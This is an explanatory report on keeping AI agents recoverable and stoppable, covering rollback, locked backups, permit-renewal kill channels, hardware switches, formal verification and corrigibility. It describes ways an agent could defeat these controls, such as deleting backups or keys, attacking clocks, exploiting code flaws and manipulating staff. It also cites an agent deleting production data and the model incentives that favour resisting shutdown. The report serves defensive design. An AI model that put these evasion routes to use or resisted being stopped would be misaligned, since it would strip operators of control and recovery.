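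For services that don't accept reference numbers, Zheng and colleagues propose, but have not yet built, a program that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. If a restored agent repeated an action, the program would return the logged answer without carrying out the action again. If the agent requested something different, such as a payment to another person, the program would block the request until the agent explicitly started a new line of work. A second language model would decide whether two requests mean the same thing, and it could make mistakes or be tricked. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees that an outside action will happen exactly once.

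### Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

A company could reduce its need for rollback by making the agent ask before it does anything hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi propose five reversibility classes for this purpose. The examples in the table apply them to the company with the database agent.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Reading a customer's record | Act freely |
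| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Correcting an address after saving the old one | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ordering supplies that the company can return for a small fee | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing an employee's access | Ask every time |
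| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the result | Emailing a customer's record to a stranger | Never act without approval |

The class depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Correcting an address counts as R1 only if the system confirms, before the agent makes the change, that it has saved the old address. If an action has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. Unknown actions count as R4. The classes measure how reversible an action is, not how serious it is. A mistaken bulk refund might be reversible and still cause a lot of trouble.

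Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools that agents can use. About 62% of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) received R4. These labels are uncertain, because when Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with help from an AI, the new ratings matched the draft for only 75 and were stricter for 67. Much of the disagreement was about what to count, such as whether an automatic notification to an outsider makes a change irreversible.

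Toolmakers can already mark a tool as "read-only" or "destructive", but these marks do not show whether anyone can repair the damage. Waghmare and Sufi could compare a simple conversion of the marks with the draft classification for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of those, the difference would have changed whether the agent had to ask for approval.

They also applied the classes to recordings of 2,158 agent runs from earlier research. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A simple rule requiring approval before any change would have paused the agent at that action in 18 of them. A rule based on the classes and on what data the agent had already read would have paused it in all 29. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the class-based rule would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. It would have caught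 the 11 additional attacks only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak, since the address an agent requests can carry data to the site's owner. Because these were recordings, the results do not show how people would have answered the requests or what the agents would have done next.

Waghmare and Sufi tested real undo functions and found that whether they worked depended on the software and the circumstances. In Git, a program that tracks versions of code, the usual command for undoing a saved change worked in ordinary cases. When the agent had been partway through merging two versions, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsent text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor.

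The tests also suggest a way to undo an agent's change while keeping other people's later work, which restoring a whole snapshot would erase. A program can compare the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and reverse only the agent's part. This preserved a colleague's new paragraph in all four test files. When the colleague had edited the same line as the agent, the program changed nothing and left the decision to a person. In a database, the equivalent is to restore an old value only if the record still contains what the agent wrote.

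This selective undo would help the company that discovers after six weeks that its agent has merged the wrong customers, as long as it kept the original records. Vanlightly recommends logging every operation before carrying it out, so that people can later reverse it or at least work out what happened. A log also records which changes came from the agent.

Researchers have paid little attention to such recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that the stored information had affected, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The sample is not exhaustive, but Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so they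 are unlikely to have missed a large body of it.

### Backups that the agent can delete

All these methods need a surviving copy of the earlier state. At PocketOS, the agent's nine-second deletion also seemed to have destroyed the backups. Crane, the firm's founder, blamed Railway for keeping backups on the same storage volume as the live data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway offered four levels of access and that the agent had found a token with the broadest level, which covered everything in a customer's account.

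Railway stores a second set of copies at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has asked for backups. This is safer because a customer's token presumably gives no control over them. But a customer who did not know about these copies could not have included them in a recovery plan, and had to wait for Railway to act.

Railway now delays the deletion of backups, as well as volumes, by 48 hours. This helps only if someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, the data could be gone by Sunday evening, before anyone returns to the office.

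Write-once storage gives stronger protection. The owner sets a retention period when saving a file, and the storage service blocks changes and deletions until that period ends. Amazon's cloud storage has two modes for this. In "governance" mode, users with a special permission can still delete a file early, and so could an agent that obtained that permission. In "compliance" mode, nobody can delete the file early or shorten the period, including the account owner, except by closing the entire account, which deletes everything in it. The company should therefore keep its locked backups in an account that the agent's credentials cannot administer.

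The retention period must be longer than the time it takes to discover a fault. A 30-day lock would not have preserved the data from before the six-week-old merges. Longer periods cost more. If the database takes up 200 GB and the company saves a full copy every night, 90 days of backups fill 18 TB, and the company must pay for all of it even if it made the copies by mistake.

Locking a file also doesn't ensure that its contents are correct. If an agent corrupts the database on Monday, Monday night's backup preserves the corruption. An agent that can switch off the backup program can prevent new copies without touching the old ones. Staff therefore need to test restores regularly and get an alert when a backup fails to arrive.

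An agent can also destroy a locked backup that is encrypted by deleting the decryption key, which leaves the files intact but unreadable. Amazon's key service waits seven to 30 days before deleting a key, which gives staff a chance to cancel. Privacy law may require a company to erase a customer's data, which it cannot remove from a locked file. Some companies therefore encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks. This solves the legal problem but reintroduces a delete command, which the company has to protect from the agent.

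### Rolling back the model

A fault may lie in the AI model rather than in the data. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. It praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults across the service.

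OpenAI could roll back the model because it still had the old version and ran the model on its own computers. It could not have recalled a model people had already downloaded. The case also shows that a company may not know it needs to roll back until the public is using the new version. OpenAI's automated tests and trials with a small group of users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

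Restoring a model did not undo people's conversations with the faulty one, or the decisions they had made as a result. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT's memory of a user could in some cases make the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened widely. Memory is separate from the model, so changing the model does not clear it.

An agent has more of these separate parts than a chatbot. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes an agent as a combination of a model, instructions, memory, tools, the program that coordinates them, and rules on what it may do. A change to any of these can change its behaviour. For example, a faulty version of the database agent might write in its notes that customers with the same name and postcode are always duplicates. If the company then restores only the previous model, that model reads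 the note and continues to merge those customers.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that update themselves as they work. It lists many places where the influence of an earlier mistake can survive, including memories, caches, saved procedures, shared documents and small add-ons to the model. A cache of ready-made answers could keep supplying the faulty model's replies until it expired. Other agents may have copied the note about duplicates into their own instructions, and a developer may have trained a new model on the faulty one's output. The review found much research on blocking harmful information before an agent uses it, but little on repairing everything derived from that information. Recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack, because a single success shows that an attack works, while a recovery has to deal with every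 place from which the mistake might return.

To make such a repair possible, the company could label every memory and saved procedure with the version of the agent that wrote it and the sources it used. If the faulty version ran from Tuesday to Friday, staff could set aside everything it wrote then and use the labels to find whatever other agents derived from it. They would lose some correct notes, and they could not use the labels to trace what a person learned from the agent and typed back in.

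Deciding which version to restore can be difficult too. If an agent tries to improve itself in small steps, each version may look acceptable compared with the one before while the agent slowly gets worse. If a company tolerates a loss of one percentage point in accuracy per update, 20 updates could lower accuracy by 20 points without failing a check. Lonkar proposes comparing each new version's important abilities with those of a fixed earlier version instead of the latest one. New versions would also run on a small share of the work before the company adopts them fully. Lonkar has tested the statistics in a simulation but not on a real agent.

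### When the old version is the danger

In a downgrade attack, someone restores an old version to bring back a fault. This is especially hard to detect because the manufacturer signed the old version, so it passes a signature check.

The malicious program BlackLotus, which security researchers analysed in 2023, used this method against Windows. In January 2022, Microsoft had repaired a flaw in the software that starts a computer, but computers still trusted older signed copies that contained it. BlackLotus carried one of these copies and used the flaw to take control before Windows finished starting.

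Secure update systems prevent such attacks by blocking the installation of older versions. A device stores the lowest version number it will accept in a place that ordinary software cannot change, and raises that number after a security fix. Apple achieves much the same result through its own servers, which must approve a version of the operating system before an iPhone can install it. Apple usually stops approving an old version soon after it releases a new one.

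This protection conflicts with rollback, because a device that refuses older versions cannot return to one if the new version has a serious fault. Microsoft met this problem when it prepared to block the old Windows start-up files. Many recovery disks and backups contained the same files, so the block would have stopped those disks from starting a computer. Microsoft introduced the block in stages over several years and warned administrators to update their recovery disks first. During that time, computers without the block remained vulnerable to the attack.

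Designers can reduce the conflict by waiting to raise the minimum allowed version until the new one has been shown to work. Android phones that keep two copies of the operating system can install an update beside the old version and raise the minimum only after the new version has started successfully. If the new version fails to start, the phone returns to the old copy. However, a successful start rules out only the most obvious faults. The flattering version of GPT-4o started normally, and its problem emerged over several days. A developer that waited a week before raising the minimum could have restored the previous version, but attackers would also have had that week to bring back any flaw the update had repaired.

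Developers can also separate security repairs from other changes. If version 8 repairs a security flaw and version 9 only changes the agent's writing style, the minimum can stay at 8, and staff can safely return to it. If the fault is in version 8 itself, the developer can add the security repair to version 7 and release the result as version 10, which restores the old behaviour without reopening the flaw. This takes longer than restoring a stored copy, and it may be impossible for an AI model, because the same round of training can produce both the improvement and the fault. OpenAI could change GPT-4o's instructions in an evening, but it could not remove the flattery from the model and keep the rest of the update.

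Version minimums would not have prevented most of the failures in *Safe to Resume?*. Wu and colleagues distinguish their subject from traditional rollback protection, which guards against someone restoring an old state illegitimately. In their cases, an authorised user or the framework itself restored a genuine checkpoint for a good reason.

The company with the database agent can lower both risks by restoring only Monday's customer records and keeping today's permissions, safeguards, and lists of cancelled passwords and used approvals. Staff should also leave the agent stopped until someone has compared the restored records with what has happened outside the database since Monday, such as refunds the bank has paid and emails the agent has sent. If they later want to restore an old safeguard, perhaps because a new filter is blocking legitimate work, they should treat that as a releasing override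 and require the same approvals.

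## Can the channel be placed beyond a capable agent's reach?

Careful rollback is of little use if the agent can delete the backups or ignore the stop command. Since about 1970, engineers have worked on a version of this problem, which is how to keep a program running inside a system from controlling the part that limits it. Their methods can put a recovery channel beyond the reach of the agent's ordinary commands, but the agent may still get through by exploiting a flaw in the code, breaking the cryptography or deceiving the people who operate the channel.

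### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locks, guards and encrypted lines kept outsiders away but could not stop a malicious user who had an account and could run programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor to deal with such users. Whenever a program tries to read or change a file or start another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do.

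Anderson required that the system always invoke the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The operating system of a Honeywell computer showed how a design could fail these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted this restriction whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. People therefore had to trust the operating system, which had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and was too large to check.

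The company with the database agent could build its monitor as a gateway, a small program on a separate computer between the agent and the database. The gateway would hold the only database password, and the agent could only send requests to the gateway. This setup fails the first requirement if the agent finds another password in an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent found a token. It fails the second if the agent can edit the gateway's code, perhaps through a routine software update.

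The gateway's size depends on which requests it accepts. A gateway that accepts twenty fixed operations, such as "change this customer's address", can be short. One that accepts any database command needs far more code to determine what each command would do. Nobody can completely analyse a large language model, so a model that reviews the agent's requests can supplement the gateway but does not meet Anderson's standard.

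Anderson also listed what the reference monitor does not cover. It depends on the system identifying each user correctly, guards and locks protecting the equipment, nobody interfering with the communications, and the hardware working. Even a perfect gateway will carry out commands from someone who logs in with a stolen staff password.

### Separating the company's controls

A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold them. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls this separation of privilege. It says that once the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. The company could apply the idea at four levels.

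| What to separate | Arrangement | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The agent's login cannot change permissions, stop the gateway or delete backups | The agent uses its own login to remove a safeguard |
| Machine | The gateway and backups are on computers where the agent cannot run code | The agent edits the gateway's program or ends its process |
| Network | The agent's machine can send requests to the gateway but cannot connect to its control page | The agent guesses passwords or floods the page with traffic |
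| Staff | The agent's daily supervisor cannot change the gateway alone | One deceived or dishonest employee removes both the limits and the alarm |

A system that the agent's machine and the gateway both rely on can undo this separation. For example, many companies have a central directory that decides who may log in to every computer. If both use it, an agent that obtains a directory administrator's password can log in to both. A shared update system creates the same risk. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended minimising such common mechanisms.

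They also showed why a simple list of permissions can mislead. To find out whether someone can read a file, an auditor must ask who may read it, who may change that permission, who may change the rule about changing it, and so on. The company would have to trace everyone and everything that can alter the gateway, then everything that can alter those. Such a search would have found the PocketOS token only if someone had known what the token could do.

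The checks must also apply during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "complete mediation" requires. Suppose the database restarts after a power cut and accepts direct connections for two minutes until the gateway is ready. An agent that retries its requests automatically might get one through during that time, even if it wasn't looking for a gap. The database should refuse every connection until the gateway is working.

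### Permission by renewal

If the agent or a network fault blocks a stop command, the agent keeps running. Permission by renewal instead lets the agent act only while short-lived signed permits keep arriving, so cutting the channel stops the agent.

In the company, it could work as follows:

1. A permit server on its own machine signs a message allowing this agent to change customer records for 60 seconds.
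2. The agent attaches the latest permit to each request.
3. The gateway checks the signature, the agent's name and the expiry time before it passes the request to the database.
4. To stop the agent, staff tell the permit server to issue no more permits.

Revocation takes effect only when the current permit expires. If a permit lasts *L* seconds and the agent takes *r* actions a second, up to *r* × *L* actions can follow a revocation. With 60-second permits and 10 actions a second, the maximum is 600 actions, and the average is 300 if each permit replaces the last one as it expires and staff revoke permission at a random moment. Five-second permits would reduce the maximum to 50, but the server would have to issue 17,280 permits a day instead of 1,440, and a network fault of a few seconds would interrupt the agent's work.

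The company can avoid most of the delay by also sending the gateway an ordinary stop command. If the command arrives, the gateway refuses the next request; otherwise, the permit soon expires. Neither method prevents damage done by a single action. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with one command, and any practical permit would have lasted long enough for that. For irreversible actions, the gateway should require a separate single-use permit that covers one specific action.

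Some actions might also continue after the permit has expired. If the gateway checks the permit only when the agent opens a connection, a connection opened at two o'clock may still work at five. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying on the remembered result of a check after someone's authority has changed. The gateway should therefore check every request. The agent might have scheduled a task that the database will run overnight under the database's own authority, so the stop procedure also has to cancel pending tasks.

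### The signing key, the clock and the permit server

Anyone who obtains the permit server's signing key can keep the agent running indefinitely. A hardware security module stops a thief from copying the key, but it signs whatever an authorised program submits. An intruder who controls the permit server could therefore obtain permits without seeing the key. The server should refuse to sign permits that last longer than a fixed limit, and a separate machine should record every permit it issues.

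The agent could also attack the gateway's clock, since turning it back by an hour would make permits from the past hour valid again. Many computers set their clocks from network messages that they do not authenticate, so the agent might not need access to the gateway. To prevent this, the gateway can send the permit server a new random number for each permit and accept only a signed reply that contains it. The gateway then counts 60 seconds on its own internal timer, starting when it sent the number, so the time of day no longer matters. The gateway will reject an old permit because it contains the wrong number.

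If the permit server fails, the agent stops. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which refuse access unless something explicitly allows it. They argued that people soon notice a fault that wrongly refuses access but may miss one that wrongly allows it. An agent that runs a vital service would still need a safe state to fall back on.

A permit server that works 99.9% of the time would stop the agent for about nine hours a year. If the company adds a second server that fails independently, both would be down at once for only about 32 seconds a year. But an intruder could then get permits from either server, and a fault in shared software could still stop both together.

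A long outage also puts pressure on staff, who may hurriedly issue a 30-day permit so that work can continue. That permit is a releasing override, and an attacker might cause an outage to get one. The company should decide in advance who can extend a permit and for how long.

### Moving the control into hardware

Some researchers want to build permission by renewal into AI chips, where software running on the chip could not edit the check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware controls that governments might use. One, designed by James Petrie, would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block has an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. If no signed licence arrives to renew the allowance, the block disrupts the circuits it guards and the chip stops working properly. The design does not need a trusted clock because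 the allowance measures work instead of time.

Each block would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Ansari considers the estimate tight, because designers would also need circuits to resist attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

These off-switches do not exist yet. Ansari rates them as requiring research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites one estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. Building on existing security features could speed this up. The H100 already has a secret key built in at the factory, checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, and can prove to another computer which software it is running.

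Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) reached a similar judgement in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They rated controls inside chips low for readiness, but gave data-centre controls, including switches that turn chips off, their highest rating, which means that no technological hurdle remains. Ansari also notes that cloud companies already routinely suspend customers' accounts. For now, the practical places for a hardware control are therefore the power supply, the network equipment and the cloud account.

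Both reviews mainly consider whether governments could control chips that belong to someone else. The attackers Ansari considers include companies avoiding licence fees and states that can cut open a chip and alter its circuits. The company with the database agent has an easier task, because it wants its own control to work and its agent cannot physically handle the chip. The agent would have to attack through software, and Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle defend against attacks on a chip's basic software and licence checks. The company loses this advantage if the agent persuades a person to handle the equipment for it.

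The available controls also depend on where the agent and its model run. A company that owns the agent's machine can fit a power switch and control it over a separate network. If the agent uses a model on another firm's computers, the company cannot switch them off, but its own gateway can still block the agent's requests. Cutting power to one machine also does not stop a copy of the agent on another.

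### When recovery depends on what has failed

A company that protects its recovery channel from the agent can still lose it if the channel depends on the system it is meant to recover. In Facebook's October 2021 outage, for example, a faulty maintenance command cut off both the company's data centres and its engineers' tools.

*What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that Facebook's network management system had issued the command only to measure spare capacity. An auditing tool should have blocked it, but a bug in the tool let it through. Facebook also ran servers that translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses. When these servers could no longer reach the data centres, they withdrew the announcements that tell the rest of the internet how to find them, so nobody could reach them even though they were still working.

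Withdrawing a server that has lost contact makes sense if the others still work. At Facebook, all the servers lost contact at once, so this precaution took the whole company off the internet. The tools engineers needed for the repair relied on the same domain names and network. Engadget reported that after restoring the connection, Facebook brought its services back gradually because of the surge in demand for power and computing.

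The company with the database agent could easily create a similar loop. Suppose staff control the permit server through the company's login system, which keeps its list of employees in the database that the agent maintains. If the agent damages that list, nobody can log in to stop it, and the permit server keeps issuing permits automatically. A safer permit server would stop issuing permits unless staff confirmed at regular intervals that the agent should continue.

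Engineers can find such loops by drawing an arrow from each component to everything it needs, then following the arrows from the recovery channel. If any path leads to the system the channel must recover, they need to break that path. The drawing should include things outside the computers, such as electronic door locks and a list of emergency telephone numbers. Staff can find dependencies missing from the drawing by running a drill. They would switch off a test copy of the database and the login system, then try to stop the agent and restore the data.

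Removing a loop usually means adding a separate password, machine or network, and each gives an intruder another target. Fred Cohen, a security expert quoted in Communications of the ACM, thought Facebook's main mistake was letting a single action have such a large effect. The company could reduce that risk by reconfiguring one part of the system at a time, so that a fault does not reach every control at once.

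### Flaws in the code

An agent with no permission to change the gateway may still find a programming error that lets it through. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that an attacker can search for such an error even when a direct attack is logically impossible, and that nobody can reliably estimate how long the search will take. AI has made the search much shorter. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) states that most software is full of bugs, which AI can now easily find and exploit.

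Finding flaws has become quicker than repairing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports the results of a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. Reviewers counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. An agent does not need to discover a new flaw if it can use a known one before the company installs the repair.

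A small gateway gives the agent less code to search for flaws. Suppose, with invented figures, that each 1,000 lines of code contain an average of 0.1 exploitable flaws, and that flaws occur independently. A 1,000-line gateway would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, while a million-line system would contain about 100 on average. But the gateway also needs an operating system and a network connection, and a flaw in either could defeat it.

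A software error can also make strong cryptography useless. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes a review of the Miden virtual machine, which handles digital money. The security firm Trail of Bits spent six months having AI agents build tools for the review. The tools revealed that the software failed to check one of the values it received, so an attacker could have forged signatures and stolen customers' money without breaking the signature scheme itself. The company's gateway could contain a similar fault in how it checks permits.

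An AI model may now write most of a laboratory's code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its figure from the company's own securities filing. Such a laboratory may have a model write part of the safeguards for later models. The model might make a mistake that other copies of it also miss, or a dishonest or compromised model might leave a hidden way in. Anderson worried about "trap doors" of this kind in 1972 and wanted vetted people to write the security functions in a secure environment. He also wanted assurance about the compilers that turn programmers' code into machine instructions.

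Tests alone cannot remove this worry. Anderson discussed "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system. If they succeed, they have found a flaw, but if they fail, the owner knows only that this team did not find one. The same applies when a company asks an agent to escape from a test environment and it fails.

### What machine-checked proofs add

Formal verification can give stronger evidence. Programmers write a precise statement of what a program must do, called a specification, and prove mathematically that the program satisfies it. A small proof checker confirms every step. This check does not depend on the honesty of the proof's author, so a company can accept a proof from an AI it does not trust, as long as people understand the specification and trust the checker.

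Until recently, the work was too slow for most software. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had produced proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this took a few weeks. The team began with existing tests that feed random data into a program to see whether it crashes. Claude then proved that the program would exit normally for every possible input under 64 megabytes, whereas a test can try only some of them.

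The proofs cover the compiled code, so they also rule out crashes introduced by a faulty compiler. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. No person could check that much by hand. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that earlier random tests had missed.

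These proofs would not be enough for the company's gateway. They cover only 239 of the ways a program might use the libraries. They also assume a simplified computer in which a program does one thing at a time, while a real gateway handles many requests at once. The model uses RISC-V processors, but most data centres use other kinds. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more common but harder to model. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

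Even if the gateway never crashes, it could approve an expired permit. The company needs a further proof that the gateway passes on a request only if its permit is genuine, current and issued to the agent making the request. If the specification omits the last condition, a gateway that accepts another agent's permit will still satisfy it, and the proof checker will not detect the error.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example of a bad specification. Researchers gave an AI tool the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). When the tool translated the claim into formal language, it required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

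Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification firm, which has an interest in stressing the need for experts, but they cite independent studies with similar results. In one, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed the computer's basic checks, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

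The company's gateway is nevertheless a good candidate for verification because it can be small and its purpose is easy to state. Experts took years to verify the about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. If AI wrote most of the proof, the company's experts could focus on the specification. The company would still have to trust the hardware and any software that the proof leaves out.

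### Weak cryptography

A verified gateway will accept a forged permit if the agent can break the signature scheme. Two results from 2026 show different ways AI has made this risk more serious.

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. This took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

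Reducing a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would cut the attacker's work by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The discovery was a success for the review process and put no real systems at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK. But an attacker who found such a weakness in a scheme already in use would have kept it secret.

The other result came from running a known method faster. RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, is secure only while nobody can find the two prime numbers multiplied to make the public key. The previous public record for factoring a challenge number, set in 2020, was 829 bits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. Their AI agents adapted existing software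 to run on graphics processors. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1024-bit keys.

Keys of 1024 bits have been out of date for years, but some old equipment still uses them. NIST estimates that a 2048-bit key takes about four billion (2³²) times as much work to break. The RSA record is therefore a reason for the company to replace old keys, but not to expect that an agent will soon factor a modern one. HAWK is more worrying for a designer, because a longer key may not help if someone discovers a better attack.

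The company can prepare for such a discovery by requiring two signatures on each permit, using schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an agent would have to break both. The company should also be able to replace a scheme quickly, which is easy for a gateway but hard for a chip. In Petrie's design, the public keys are in permanent memory and the circuits can check only one kind of signature, so if that scheme failed, the owner would have to replace the chip.

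The company needs a larger margin of safety for its encrypted backups than for its permits. It can cancel a broken signing key, but an agent that has copied a backup can wait years for a better method of attack.

A more ambitious proposal uses cryptography to enclose the AI itself. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum post, proposes running a model entirely on encrypted data. A group of people would hold shares of the key and could stop the model by destroying enough of those shares. According to the post, this would require an enormous amount of computation, and the AI might break the encryption. Commenters objected more simply that someone has to read the model's decrypted answers to judge whether it is behaving badly, and the model could try to manipulate that person.

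### The people who operate the channel

Attackers have long found it easier to deceive staff than to break encryption. Hackers have talked helpdesks into resetting passwords, and criminals robbed the engineering firm Arup in early 2024, without needing a software flaw. An employee of Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after joining a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues.

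Language models can now do much of this work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) describes an experiment that sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. A model researched each person online and wrote a message to suit them. Of those who received one of these messages, 54% clicked the link, the same proportion as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary junk email.

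Models can also change people's opinions in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) arranged short online debates in which 900 people faced either another person or the model. When the model had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without these facts, it did about as well as a human. Both experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

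This evidence is indirect. Clicking a link or changing one's view on a political topic is easier than restarting a suspended agent against company rules, and nobody in these experiments was trained to operate a recovery channel. But an agent that has worked with the same staff for months may know far more about them than the models in the experiments knew about their opponents. It can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%.

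The company can limit such attempts by preventing the agent from contacting the people who approve releases. The agent would submit requests through a fixed form, with a limit on how many it can send. Approvers should see what the gateway recorded and exactly what will change, not only the agent's explanation. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people make mistakes when a security system's controls do not match their idea of what they want to protect. An approval page full of technical codes would encourage staff to rely on the agent's summary.

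Staff also need to confirm requests through a route that the requester did not choose. If the finance director appears on a video call and asks them to restart the agent, they should hang up and call a number from a printed list. A fixed waiting period gives them time to do this and makes claims of urgency less effective.

Even with these precautions, staff still need to use judgement. Sometimes the agent will be right that a stop was a mistake, and staff who ignore everything it reports will keep a useful system out of service. They should look for evidence they can check without the agent's help, such as a bank's own record of a payment.

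### What undecidability proves

Some researchers argue that the problem has no solution even in principle. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program and input, whether running it would harm people. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be unsolvable: no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever.

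Suppose a perfect harm detector existed. Take any harmless program *T* with an input *I*, and build a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if *T* finishes, so the detector would also reveal whether *T* finishes. Turing proved that no general method can do this, so a perfect harm detector cannot exist.

This rules out a scanner that always correctly judges whether an AI is safe. A recovery channel could still work, because it does not have to predict what a program will do. Nobody can write a program that decides, for every other program, whether it will finish, but a timer can stop any program after 60 seconds. Similarly, the gateway can refuse a request without a valid permit, whatever the agent intended.

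The theorem also concerns all possible programs, so it does not rule out proofs about particular ones. Engineers proved that seL4 meets its specification, although no method can do this for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues' result allows a checker that refuses any program it cannot prove safe, though such a checker would reject some harmless programs. Real computers have limited memory, so Turing's proof does not strictly apply to them, but they have far too many possible states to check one by one.

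Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that only watches a program's steps and stops it when necessary can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes definite at some step. "Never change a record without a valid permit" is such a rule, but "Never harm a customer" is much harder to enforce because the gateway would have to recognise harm in each request. If the agent has permission to correct addresses and enters a wrong one, the gateway will let the change through, and the company will have to restore the correct address from its backups.

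## Would an agent leave alone a channel it could reach?

If a programming flaw or a deceived employee lets an agent reach its own stop command, what the agent does next depends on whether it has anything to gain. In this field, saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means that it tends to choose actions that lead to that outcome, not that it has feelings.

Suppose the company rewards its database agent for each duplicate record it merges. The agent can't merge records while stopped, so it could gain by blocking the stop command. If being stopped spared it a penalty for a bad night's work, it could gain by triggering the command. It could also influence whether a supervisor issues the command, by reassuring or alarming them. An AI is corrigible if it does not resist or manipulate correction and shutdown by its authorised operators.

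### The shutdown-button problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what goals would make an agent behave well around a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that would:

1. shut down when someone presses the button
2. not prevent people from pressing it
3. not press it or cause people to press it
4. build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise do its job as well as it can.

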